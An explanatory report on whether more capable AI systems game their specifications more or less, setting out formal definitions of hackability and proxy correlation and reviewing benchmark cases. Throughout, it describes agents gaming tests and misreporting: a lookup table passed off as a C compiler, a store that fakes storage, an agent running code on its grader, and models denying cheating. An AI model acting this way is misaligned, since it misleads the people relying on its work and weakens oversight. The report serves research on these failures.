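# How Model Capability, Specification Gaming and Specification Completeness Are Related

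## The question and the basic terms

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure its designers set without doing what they wanted. Researchers have observed it in game-playing programs, simulated robots and language models, and it matters more as people give AI systems longer tasks whose results nobody reads line by line. It is unclear whether more capable systems do it more or less. The answer seems to depend on how completely the designers have stated what they want. This raises the question of whether a formal model could link capability, gaming and completeness.

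A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises programs with little supervision. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks for such agents, describes a case in which an agent has to build a SQL database (SQL is the standard language for querying tables of records). The agent gets a written description and fifteen automated tests, which it can run as it works. Each test exercises a single feature: SELECT picks out columns, JOIN links two tables, GROUP BY gathers rows into groups, and HAVING filters the groups. The agent writes a separate handler for each feature, and every test passes. But the database fails on a query that joins employees to departments, groups the result by a column from the joined table and filters the groups, because the grouping code cannot find the columns that the join brought in. One database of this kind passed all of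 the visible tests but only 35% of a hidden set that combined the features.

The person who commissioned the database is the *principal*. Economists use this word for someone who delegates a task to an agent whose understanding or incentives may differ from their own, and Rudner and Toner (2021) apply the same idea to machine learning in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The *intended objective* is what the principal wants, including anything nobody wrote down, which here is a database that answers ordinary queries. The *score*, which much of the literature calls a proxy, is the measure used to train, select or judge the system. In this case it is the share of visible tests that pass. The *specification* is the instructions and the score together. The written instructions required the features to work in combination, but the tests did not check this. The agent therefore had the information it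 needed, and the omission was entirely in the score.

An *exploit* is a particular behaviour that earns score without meeting the intended objective. The SQL agent's separate handlers are a mild example. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming when it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it, whatever the system's own purposes. By that definition, the SQL agent gamed its specification, even though Zhao and colleagues say it was not deliberately cheating. It satisfied one feature-level check after another but never built the shared record of columns that would have connected the features.

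Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind used the term "specification gaming" in a 2018 list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, only for behaviours that are clearly hacks rather than poor solutions. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues defined it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and later papers cite this definition.

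The SQL database is a borderline case under the 2018 criterion. The same benchmark contains a clear case, in which an agent had to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looks up the answers there. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The broad definition is the more useful one for a question about scores, but it lets in a good deal of plain incompetence. An agent that cannot build a coherent database will also pass the easy tests and fail the hard ones. For SQL there is some evidence that ability was not the obstacle: when Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible set in a separate experiment, the difference between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler the same remedy made the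 difference 25 points larger. (A note on words: "reward hacking" sometimes means exploitation of a reward during training only, and sometimes means any specification gaming at all.)

### Two opposing expectations

Some researchers argue that a stronger optimiser finds more loopholes. An optimiser is any process that searches for behaviour with a high score, and a loophole is a way to get a high score that the designer didn't intend, often an odd one that a weak search never reaches. Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that if the specification is even slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and stays closer to the designer's intent.

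*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes an example of this on a simulated highway. The true objective was a short average commute, but the reward was for high average speed. Small neural networks learned to let a car merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp permanently. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it also raised the average commute, because the stopped car never arrived. The true objective suffered under only five of the nine faulty rewards in the paper. In the video game Riverraid, for example, where the reward was for surviving while shooting little, larger networks flew better and also earned more of the points that served as the true objective.

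The same expectation appears in recent writing about language models. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concludes that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, say that large pretrained models have not removed the old problem and can make it worse. Their evidence is a collection of anecdotes, which can show that gaming happens but not how often.

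The opposing expectation is that a stronger model understands the request better and can do the real work. Of these two claims, the one about ability is more secure. An agent that can easily build the shared record of columns has little to gain from isolated handlers, since a real database passes the same tests. Zhao and colleagues found smaller differences between visible and hidden pass rates among stronger models, which they explain partly by those models' greater ability to do the real work. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) kept the models fixed and made the puzzles harder (fewer guesses in Wordle, more disks in the Tower of Hanoi), and the rate of hacking rose with difficulty for most models. That fits the idea that systems turn to exploits when they can't do the work honestly. The support is indirect, since the task varied rather than the model, and it is limited by having only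 ten games in each setting.

Evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, complicates the claim about understanding. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code, showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. METR concluded that failure to understand was not the cause. Knowing what the principal wants reduces gaming only to the extent that this knowledge affects what the system does. A system's *internalisation* is the weight it gives to the intended objective itself, as opposed to the score, and it does not necessarily rise with comprehension.

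Both expectations can be true because "capability" covers several abilities with different effects. A larger *search reach* means that a system or training process can find more behaviours, including more unusual ones, and therefore more exploits. Skill at the task raises the score that honest work can earn. Which effect dominates depends on the task. The US standards institute NIST describes a study in which researchers built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, and more capable models generally cheated more on them, as one would expect when skill can't raise the honest score. Skill can help in the SQL task, because honest work can earn full marks there; a reference database passes every visible and hidden test.

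The measured effect of capability can also depend on how far optimisation has gone. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies agents that optimise an imperfect reward, and describes a common pattern in which the true objective at first improves along with that reward, then declines as optimisation continues. If one team compares systems on the rising part of such a curve and another on the falling part, they will correctly report opposite effects of capability.

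### Three readings of "the gap"

People also disagree because they mean different things by the gap between what the principal specified and what the principal wanted. In this report, S(b) is the score of a behaviour b and V(b) is its intended value, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The behaviour the system chooses is b*.

The *specification gap* is the disagreement between S and V over all behaviours the system could produce. One can summarise it by the largest difference or by an average. The gap exists before the system acts. In Rudner and Toner's terms, it is the gap between the "ideal specification" and the "design specification".

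The *realised gap*, S(b*) − V(b*), is how much better the chosen behaviour looks than it is. The difference in pass rates that Zhao and colleagues report measures a gap of this kind. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a "proxy gap", which is the same quantity with the sign reversed.

The *shortfall* measures what the principal lost. It is the best intended value the system could have reached minus the value it reached, or max V(b) − V(b*).

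If the hidden pass rate is used as a rough measure of intended value, the realised gap for the SQL database is 1.00 − 0.35, or 0.65. The measure is rough because the hidden suite has eleven tests, so each test changes the pass rate by about nine percentage points. The shortfall cannot be calculated from these numbers because it depends on the best database this agent could have written. If 0.35 was its best, the shortfall is zero. In that case the principal has a misleading test report, but the agent could not have supplied a better database.

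We can say more about the C compiler because, earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table instead because it scored higher. The realised gap rose from 10 points to 97, and the shortfall was at least 43 points, since the agent had already shown it could write a better compiler.

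To see the three quantities come apart, imagine two agents that face the same SQL tests. The figures are invented.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the database delivered | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Its intended value | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Best intended value within reach | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Intended value of the worst full-score exploit within reach | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Specification gap (largest disagreement) | 0.65 | 1.00 |
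| Realised gap | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Shortfall | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The stronger agent delivers a better database, and its realised gap is smaller. But its shortfall is seven times as large, because it could have written a nearly perfect database and stopped at a half-integrated design that already passed every test. The specification gap is also larger, although the tests are the same, because the stronger agent could have written a lookup table, which the weaker one would not have found. Readers could therefore use this table to argue that capability narrowed the gap or widened it, depending on which gap they mean.

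A mathematical result partly supports the separation. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a distance between two reward functions and proves that it gives an upper bound on the loss from optimising one when performance is judged by the other. No such distance can give a lower bound in every environment. For example, if all courses of action earn the same return, the loss is zero even when the two rewards differ greatly. A small specification gap, measured in this way, therefore rules out a large shortfall, but a large gap only means that one is possible.

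### What a formal relationship would have to provide

The claim that "smarter systems game more" is hard to test as it stands. Making it a formal relationship requires defining the variables so that others can measure them, predicting whether one rises or falls when another changes, and stating the conditions under which the prediction holds. Some possible observation must also count against it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) offers a model that attempts to meet all these requirements.

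In their model, a task has N dimensions of quality, and the score measures K of them. The ratio K/N is the score's *coverage*. The agent divides a limited budget B of effort among the dimensions. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the score drives the agent's behaviour, and 1 − λ is the internalisation. They prove that there is a shortfall when K is smaller than N, meaning that the agent's division of effort is worth less to the principal than the best use of the same budget. They predict that the agent will put too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions. The result does not hold if the score covers every dimension, if quality has only one dimension, or if the agent does not respond to the score. They propose testing the theory by giving the same AI model more tools. Quality on the unmeasured dimensions should then get worse, and if it does not, that would be evidence against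 the theory.

The proof leaves the role of capability partly unresolved. It shows that a shortfall exists at any budget, but not whether it grows or shrinks as the budget rises. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some threshold a more capable agent will spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, and that the principal may then end up worse off than with a weaker agent. Part of their argument for this is still missing.

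A researcher can easily make the model impossible to disprove by accident. If they estimate λ from how much a system games, and then use λ to explain how much it games, the model will fit any result. Wang and Huang avoid this circularity by estimating λ from a comparison of the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. Their N is harder to determine because it depends on how the analyst divides quality into parts. They answer that the main result needs only K < N, which is fair for a proof that a shortfall exists but does not help to compare one specification with another. For example, the SQL tests cover all four features. If each of the six pairs of features also counts as a requirement, the same tests cover four of ten requirements, and coverage falls from 100% to 40% even though the tests, the database and the agent have not changed.

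## What makes a specification complete

Coverage depends on how an analyst counts requirements, so it is too loose a definition of completeness for a model that links completeness to capability. There are at least three alternatives. Engineers who verify software mathematically call a specification complete if it permits all acceptable behaviour and nothing else. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, some researchers ask whether the reward ever reverses the intended ranking of two courses of action. Others ask whether the reward correlates with the intended objective in ordinary use. These definitions give conflicting results even on very small examples, mostly because they depend on different sets of behaviours.

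### Permitting only acceptable behaviour

A formal specification is a machine-readable description of correct and incorrect behaviour. Greaves suggests in a Cambridge lecture note, *Is a formal specification complete?*, that a complete one might describe every allowable behaviour and prohibit all the rest. Most are not complete in this sense. A typical one might list some safety assertions (the lift never moves with its doors open) and a few liveness assertions (the lift eventually comes when someone calls it). A lift could satisfy all of them and still do things its designer knows are wrong. The designer can keep adding assertions, but it is unclear when to stop.

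A specification needs to meet only half of this definition to prevent gaming. If every behaviour that passes is acceptable, there are no exploits, even if the specification also rules out some good work. That strictness does cause shortfall for the principal. For example, a specification that rejects every program can't be gamed, but it also leaves the principal without a program.

A proof that a program meets its specification does not check whether the specification is right. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, distinguish several ways an accepted program can still be wrong. There is an "evaluation gap" if the tests miss a violation of the written requirements, a "requirement gap" if those requirements differ from what people want, and a "model gap" if the assumed environment differs from the one the program will run in. A sound proof closes the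 evaluation gap but not the other two.

The SQL database is an example of the evaluation gap, since only its tests were at fault. Krentsel and colleagues would not call this reward hacking, because they reserve the term for programs that benefit from a requirement gap or a model gap. This report defines reward hacking more broadly and includes this case.

One of their examples is a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. An agent told to make the store faster raised its throughput sixfold, and the new program passed every correctness test. It regenerated each value on request instead of storing it, which worked because the benchmark used predictable values. Nobody had written down the requirement that the store keep the values its users supply. Unpredictable test values would have exposed the trick, but the requirement would still have been unwritten.

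Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap is closed. People can often judge a concrete behaviour more easily than they can state the rule it breaks. They also discover requirements by using the system. For example, someone may see the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Economists make a similar point about contracts, which can't list every contingency. A model trained to predict people's judgements could match every past judgement and still be wrong about a new case, so it wouldn't show that the gap is closed either.

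The argument is weaker for closed tasks. If the task is to sort a list, "the output is in order and contains the same items as the input" is a complete specification of the output. But few people would give an autonomous agent such a small task.

### Counting requirements

Engineers can rarely show that a specification is complete, so they measure its coverage instead. For tests of a chip component, Greaves mentions two possible measures. An assertion often holds if any one of several conditions is true, so the first measure is the percentage of those conditions that were at some point the only one true. The second is the percentage of the component's reachable states that the tests covered. The two percentages can differ for the same tests, and splitting one condition into two changes the first percentage even if the tests stay the same. Engineers also can't use either percentage to detect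 a requirement that nobody wrote.

K/N has the same weakness, which gets worse as tasks grow. A database with twenty features has 190 pairs of features and more than a million combinations in all. If the tests exercise each feature once, they cover all of the requirements when N counts single features, about a tenth when N also counts pairs, and almost none when N counts every combination. Fixing the list of requirements in advance avoids this ambiguity. K/N can then be used to compare two test suites for the same task fairly, but not suites for different tasks, because their requirements are divided up in different ways.

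Even with a fixed list, scores with equal coverage can omit requirements of very different importance. Suppose the key-value store has ten requirements and two scores each measure nine of them, for a coverage of 90%. One score omits the requirement that error messages be readable, and the other omits the requirement that the store keep the values it receives. An agent that exploits the first omission delivers a working store with cryptic error messages, while an agent that exploits the second can deliver a program that runs much faster because it stores nothing.

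These omissions differ in the value at stake and in what the agent gains. Cryptic messages save a little effort and earn no extra score, whereas dropping storage raises the measured throughput. Dropping storage also makes some of the other nine requirements easy to fake, since a program that knows the test values can return them without any of the machinery those requirements were meant to check. Giving each requirement a fixed weight for its importance would not capture this dependence between requirements. Models that use K/N, such as Wang and Huang's, need further assumptions about how effort on one requirement affects the rest.

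### Never reversing a ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, avoid counting altogether. They compare policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let R₁ and R₂ be two reward functions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under each, with later rewards discounted. The two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies Π, in a given environment, if there are policies π and π′ in Π such that

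J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Let R₁ be the intended objective and R₂ the score. The pair is hackable if moving from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the score and lowers the intended value. Otherwise it is unhackable. A pair can be unhackable even if the score treats two policies as equal when one of them is better.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The table shows the paper's four cases, with coverage added.

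| Intended value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Score for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Coverage | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3/3 | Yes |

In the second case, cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the principal prefers the latter. In the last case, the score covers every room but ranks the attic and bedroom together (score 2, value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (score 1, value 3). So a score that covers every room can be hackable even when one that ignores the kitchen is not. As a rule of thumb for this example, Skalse and colleagues suggest that omitting details is safe if together they matter less than any single detail that remains. They found no simple rule for safe omissions, so they check every pair of room sets.

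Suppose a system chooses once among several designs. Policy a always submits design a, and likewise for the others. The numbers are invented and share one scale.

| Policy | Intended value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 2 |
| d | 0 | 4 |

Suppose first that the system can reach only a, b and c. The score correctly ranks a above both b and c. It ties b with c even though b is better, but the definition allows ties, so the score is unhackable. A system that maximises it submits a, the best design available.

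Then suppose that a more capable system can also reach d, which might be like the lookup table that passed for a C compiler. Design d has the highest score and the lowest value, so score and value rank it in opposite order relative to every other design. The score is now hackable, and a system that maximises it delivers a value of 0 when it could have delivered 3. The only change is that the system can reach d, since the tests and the principal's wishes are the same as before.

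Completeness in this sense therefore depends on both the score and the set of policies considered. If that set contains every policy a system can reach, completeness also depends on how far the system can search, and hence on its capability. Enlarging the set keeps every existing reversal and may add new ones, so greater reach can make an unhackable score hackable but can't make a hackable score unhackable. The principal can do that only by changing the score or by preventing some behaviours.

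### Why nearly every score is hackable in principle

The system in the example could only choose a single design with certainty. Suppose it can also choose at random, and submits design a one time in four and design c otherwise. On average, this policy scores 2.25 and has a value of 1.5. Policy b scores 2 and has a value of 2. The score ranks the random policy above b, although b is better, so the score is hackable even without d.

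Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their first theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must be *equivalent*, meaning they rank all the policies identically. The only exception is when one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same value and so can never reverse the other's ranking.

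The proof rests on how rewards add up. The *visit count* of a state and an action is the number of times a policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The value of a policy is each visit count multiplied by the corresponding reward, summed over all states and actions:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the visit count of action a in state s under π. One can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A reward function is then like a uniform slope across the space of points. Policies of equal value lie on flat contours at right angles to the slope, and value rises steadily in one direction.

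Small changes to the action probabilities of a policy inside the open set can move its point a little in every direction that the visit counts allow. If one reward rises towards the north and the other towards the north-east, a small step to the east-south-east lowers the first and raises the second, which is a reversal. Such a step exists whenever the two rewards rise in different directions. If the directions are exactly opposite, any step that raises one reward lowers the other. The two rewards can therefore avoid a reversal only if they rise in the same direction near this policy. Because each reward's slope is the same everywhere, they then rank all the policies identically.

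Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies under two natural restrictions that a designer might use to exclude policies no sensible system would follow. One keeps only policies within some small margin of the best achievable reward, and the other keeps only policies that are nearly deterministic. The theorem applies because each of these sets contains an open set.

Finite sets of policies allow exceptions because there are gaps between the points. Skalse and colleagues construct one by gradually changing the intended reward into its own negative, which would reverse every ranking. With finitely many policies, there is a first moment when a strict ranking becomes a tie. No ranking has reversed by then, so the altered reward is unhackable, but it is no longer equivalent to the original. The score in the four-policy example has this form. Raising the score of c from 1 to 2 makes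 it tie with b, and any further increase would reverse the two.

However, not every tie is possible. They describe a ranking of the four deterministic policies in a world with two states and two actions. A reward function can tie the lowest two policies, but none can tie the middle two without reversing some other pair or making all four policies equal.

Their original theorem about finite sets needed a small correction. It stated that a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable score exists whenever at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this condition is too weak. With exactly two policies, for instance, no such score exists, because a score that ranks them as intended is equivalent to the intended reward, one that reverses them is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial.

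The same thing happens with any number of policies whose visit counts are collinear (all on one line). The reward then determines only whether value rises, falls or stays level along the line, so the corrected theorem requires visit counts that are not collinear. Policies a, b and c meet this condition because each takes a different action. If b were an even mixture of a and c, any reward that tied b with c would also tie a with them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats the omission as a minor oversight. It also rederives the theorem about open sets by a different method, which independently supports that result.

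The open-set theorem is probably more relevant to trained systems, because many of them choose actions with some randomness and training shifts the probabilities in small steps. The theorem doesn't fit these systems exactly. A network of limited size may not be able to produce every nearby policy, and Skalse and colleagues prove their results only for environments with finitely many states and actions. Still, they conclude that a reward function learned from data is almost certainly hackable.

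This makes hackability hard to use as a measure of completeness. If nearly every score is hackable even for weak systems, a yes-or-no answer can't show that a score has become less complete as systems improve. To address this, Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the two policies differ in intended value by more than some tolerance ε.

In the four-policy example, a reversal between two random mixtures of a, b and c always lowers intended value by less than 1, while moving from a to d lowers it by 3. With ε = 1, the score is unhackable for the system that can reach only a, b and c, even if it chooses at random, and hackable for the system that can reach d. The tolerance makes hackability depend on capability again, but someone has to choose it, which requires knowing how much intended value could be lost.

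### Correlation under a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the ranking definition too restrictive to be useful. They say that a score is unhackable under it only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward, which omits the exceptions for finite sets. Their main objection, which doesn't depend on this omission, is that a definition should separate reasonable scores, which people choose because they work under some expected range of behaviour, from scores that were never related to the objective. They also think it should specify how bad the outcome must be to count as hacking.

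They meet both demands by comparing everything with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. A score qualifies as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where R is the true reward and π maximises the proxy.

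The simulated highway that Pan and colleagues studied illustrates the definition. When cars drive roughly as humans do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. But human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the correlation gives almost no information about what happens if a car does. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised for speed alone, the true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,400.

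They tested four other environments: pandemic control, insulin dosing, a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained on a learned reward. In all of them, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy reduced the true reward below the base policy's level. A positive correlation therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking. The results don't show how often correlated proxies fail, because earlier researchers had already used several of these environments as examples of reward hacking.

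The four-policy example shows why the correlation can mislead. If the base policy chooses a, b and c equally often and never chooses d, its average value is 2 and the correlation between score and intended value is 0.87, whether or not d is within reach. If d is out of reach, the best-scoring policy is a, with a value of 3, and the proxy is not hackable. If d is within reach, the best-scoring policy is d, with a value of 0, and the proxy is hackable.

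*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the older one based on rankings, and the example shows the difference. With random mixtures of a, b and c, the score reverses some rankings, so it is hackable under the older definition. It is not hackable under the newer one, because it still leads to a, which beats the base policy. However, a less strict definition can miss real losses. If the weaker of the two SQL agents in the previous section is the base policy, the stronger agent's shortfall of 0.35 does not count as hacking under the newer definition, because that agent delivered the better database.

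The correlation becomes more informative together with a measure of how far the system has moved from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of the standard deviation under that policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much more often the new policy visits some states and actions than the base policy does. If the new policy always makes the same choice, χ² is 1/p − 1, where p is the base policy's probability of that choice.

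For the policy that always chooses a, χ² is 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2. The score rises by 1.41 standard deviations, and the formula guarantees that intended value rises by at least 0.82 standard deviations. The actual rise is 1.22. The formula does not apply to d, because it requires the new policy to take only actions that the base policy sometimes took.

Suppose the base policy had chosen d one time in a hundred and the other three equally often. The correlation would still be 0.71. But for the policy that always chooses d, χ² would be 99 and the lower bound on the gain would be about −5 standard deviations, which is too low to be useful.

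A designer can use the formula by penalising departures from the base policy during training, and in all five environments the best versions of this penalty did better than the base policy. But the guarantee favours systems that stay close to familiar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which the formula can't certify any improvement, even though a policy would improve both the score and the true reward. A more capable system is useful partly because it finds solutions the base policy never tried, and for those the designer has neither a guarantee of improvement nor evidence of harm.

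### From possible reversals to actual gaming

A score is hackable if a harmful exchange of score for value exists, whether or not a particular system will find it. Skalse and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about the order in which a search process tries policies, and they write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Proving a score unhackable on everything a system can reach would rule out harmful exchanges, but proving it hackable doesn't show how often the system will game it, if at all.

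Some reversals have no effect because the system settles on neither of the two policies. In the four-policy example without d, the random mixture that outscores b still scores lower than a. A system that searches thoroughly ends at a, but one that stops early might settle on the mixture.

A more capable cleaning robot can even do better under a hackable score. In the last case in the table, the kitchen is worth 3 but scores only 1. If a robot has enough battery for either the kitchen alone or the attic and bedroom, it maximises its score by cleaning the attic and bedroom, which gives 0.5 less intended value than cleaning the kitchen. A robot with a larger battery cleans all three rooms and loses no intended value, even though the score is still hackable.

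Other reversals involve behaviour that a search is unlikely to find. The definition treats score and objective symmetrically, so a policy with a low score and a very high value makes a score hackable just as an exploit does. Skalse and colleagues remark that a system learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They are more concerned about simple behaviours with low scores and high value. A system may find these early in training, when its results are good and people come to trust the score. It may then abandon them as it finds ways to score higher.

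The evidence from trained systems also shows that a reversal can exist without occurring in training. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine faulty rewards did no harm in training, although the theorem gives reason to expect reversals for nearly any reward that ranks policies differently from the true one. Predicting how often a system will game its reward would require knowing how likely it is to encounter each policy as it searches. Skalse and colleagues propose a probabilistic version of their definition that would use this information, but they leave its development to later work.

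## What capability and gaming rates measure

An exploit available to a system affects the outcome only if the system finds it, prefers it to honest work and uses it successfully. These steps depend on different abilities, some of which can increase gaming while others reduce it. A single number, such as the effort budget B in Wang and Huang's model, is therefore too coarse a measure of capability.

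### The parts of capability

Search reach and *resources* (time, computing power and tools) help a system find both exploits and better honest solutions. In the SQL task, they make both the lookup table and the well-integrated database more likely. *Skill at the honest task* reduces how much an exploit could add to the score.

*Understanding of intent* means knowing the intended objective. *Understanding of the evaluator* means knowing what the evaluator checks and what it misses, for example that no visible SQL test combines two features. *Influence over the evaluator* is the ability to change the score without improving the work. In an early version of *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks for agents, one agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the machine that graded it.

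Internalisation is a disposition, so it does not belong on this list. Two systems with identical abilities can differ in it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure such dispositions, which it calls propensities. In standard models of test performance, more capability always makes success more likely. But a propensity can be too strong or too weak for a task, so in the paper's model success is most likely when the propensity falls within a middle range. In experiments on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

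In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide the best evidence for separating knowledge of exploits from their use. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on programming problems and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counted as equal to any expected answer. To measure whether programs really worked, they used a complete set of tests that the model was not trained on.

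During training, the model was asked three questions about each program in a fixed collection: whether it solves the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and, if the evaluator would wrongly accept it, how the exploit works. The model began to judge correctness at around training step 27, to predict the evaluator's verdict at around step 47, and to explain exploits at around step 103. Sustained gaming began only at around step 164.

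Around step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Its gaming rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it kept its knowledge of the exploits and still answered all three questions well for about 73% of those they showed it. When they restored the faulty tests, sustained gaming returned within 22 steps.

This does not mean that internalisation rose and then fell, because a model that optimised only for its score would also drop exploits when they no longer raised its score and resume them when they did again. The questions also show the model a finished exploit, so they test whether it can recognise one, which is easier than inventing one.

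Internalisation is easier to observe when the principal's wishes and the score conflict openly. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and related behaviour. The researchers taught OpenAI's o3 what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm preferred, then tested it where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, increasingly so as training went on. Since it had learned both sets of preferences, it is unlikely to have favoured the grader's because it didn't know the principal's wishes.

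### The factors of a gaming rate

If a gaming rate counts successes, one can write it as a product:

gaming rate = e × f × c × x

Here e is the probability that a run contains an exploit, f is the probability that the system finds it if it exists, c is the probability that the system chooses to use it once found, and x is the probability that the attempt succeeds. The equation is true by definition when there is one possible exploit per run. It becomes a theory only with added claims about how each factor changes with capability.

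Search reach and understanding of the evaluator mainly raise f. Resources raise f and x. Influence over the evaluator raises x, and can also raise e, because a system that can alter the grader can create a loophole. Internalisation lowers c. Honest skill usually lowers c too, although a skilled system may still use an exploit that saves a lot of work. Understanding of intent lowers c only if the system gives the intent some weight.

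In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) separated finding an exploit from carrying it out. They trained a small language model on scores from a judge model, which they had biased to give a bonus for a feature such as self-praise, certain words or a particular format. In six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset they ran, the model learned to exploit the bias, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it never did, although the bonus was available throughout.

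The model found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Ordinary training then made the feature more common, which gave the bonus more chances to reinforce it. Producing the feature reliably was a separate difficulty. When Wang and colleagues told the model to produce each feature, it used the specified words in every trial but produced the required format in only 66%. The format bias was also the only one the model was slow to exploit after discovering it. That comparison rests on a single training run.

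Finding an exploit and choosing to use it are harder to separate. In one experiment, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* hid the answer to a Wordle puzzle in a file. When the prompt gave the file's location, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 both read it in every run. When the file sat in the home directory among decoys, neither model ever read it. The models may have failed to find the exploit, although listing a directory takes one simple command. Perhaps they didn't consider searching, or perhaps they treated the location in the prompt as permission to read the file, in which case c changed as well as f.

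Two systems can therefore have the same gaming rate for different reasons. The figures below are invented, and the systems face different sets of tasks.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit exists (e) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The system finds it (f) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| The system chooses it (c) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| The system carries it out (x) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Rate of attempts (e × f × c) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
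| Rate of successes (e × f × c × x) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

System A tries every exploit it finds, but it finds few and its attempts often fail. System B finds nearly every exploit but usually doesn't use them. Both have a success rate of 9%. If both improved until they found every exploit, A's rate would rise to 45% and B's only to 10%. If B instead moved to A's tasks without changing, its rate would rise to about 16%.

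Models with similar exploit rates can differ in the kinds of exploits they use. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had exploit rates of 0.9% and 0.8%. GPT-4o's exploits fell mainly into two categories, and Gemini's into one.

### Attempts, successes and the size of the gap

Published gaming rates often count attempts. *Incident-Arena* uses a language model to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A run that scores at least 0.3 counts as an attempt. Attempts include looking for solution files and many other actions that did not affect the outcome. A run that scores at least 0.85 counts as an exploit, which is usually a deliberate strategy for passing the checks without making the intended repair. An exploit counts as successful only if it also earns the reward.

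The choice of level can change what a rate means. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs, or 69%, but almost none of the attempts could be linked to the reward from the ordinary records. Some attempts relied on a weakness that the evaluator did not have, so they do not fit the product above. A rate of attempts may be good evidence about a system's dispositions, while a rate of successes is more relevant to whether its scores are inflated.

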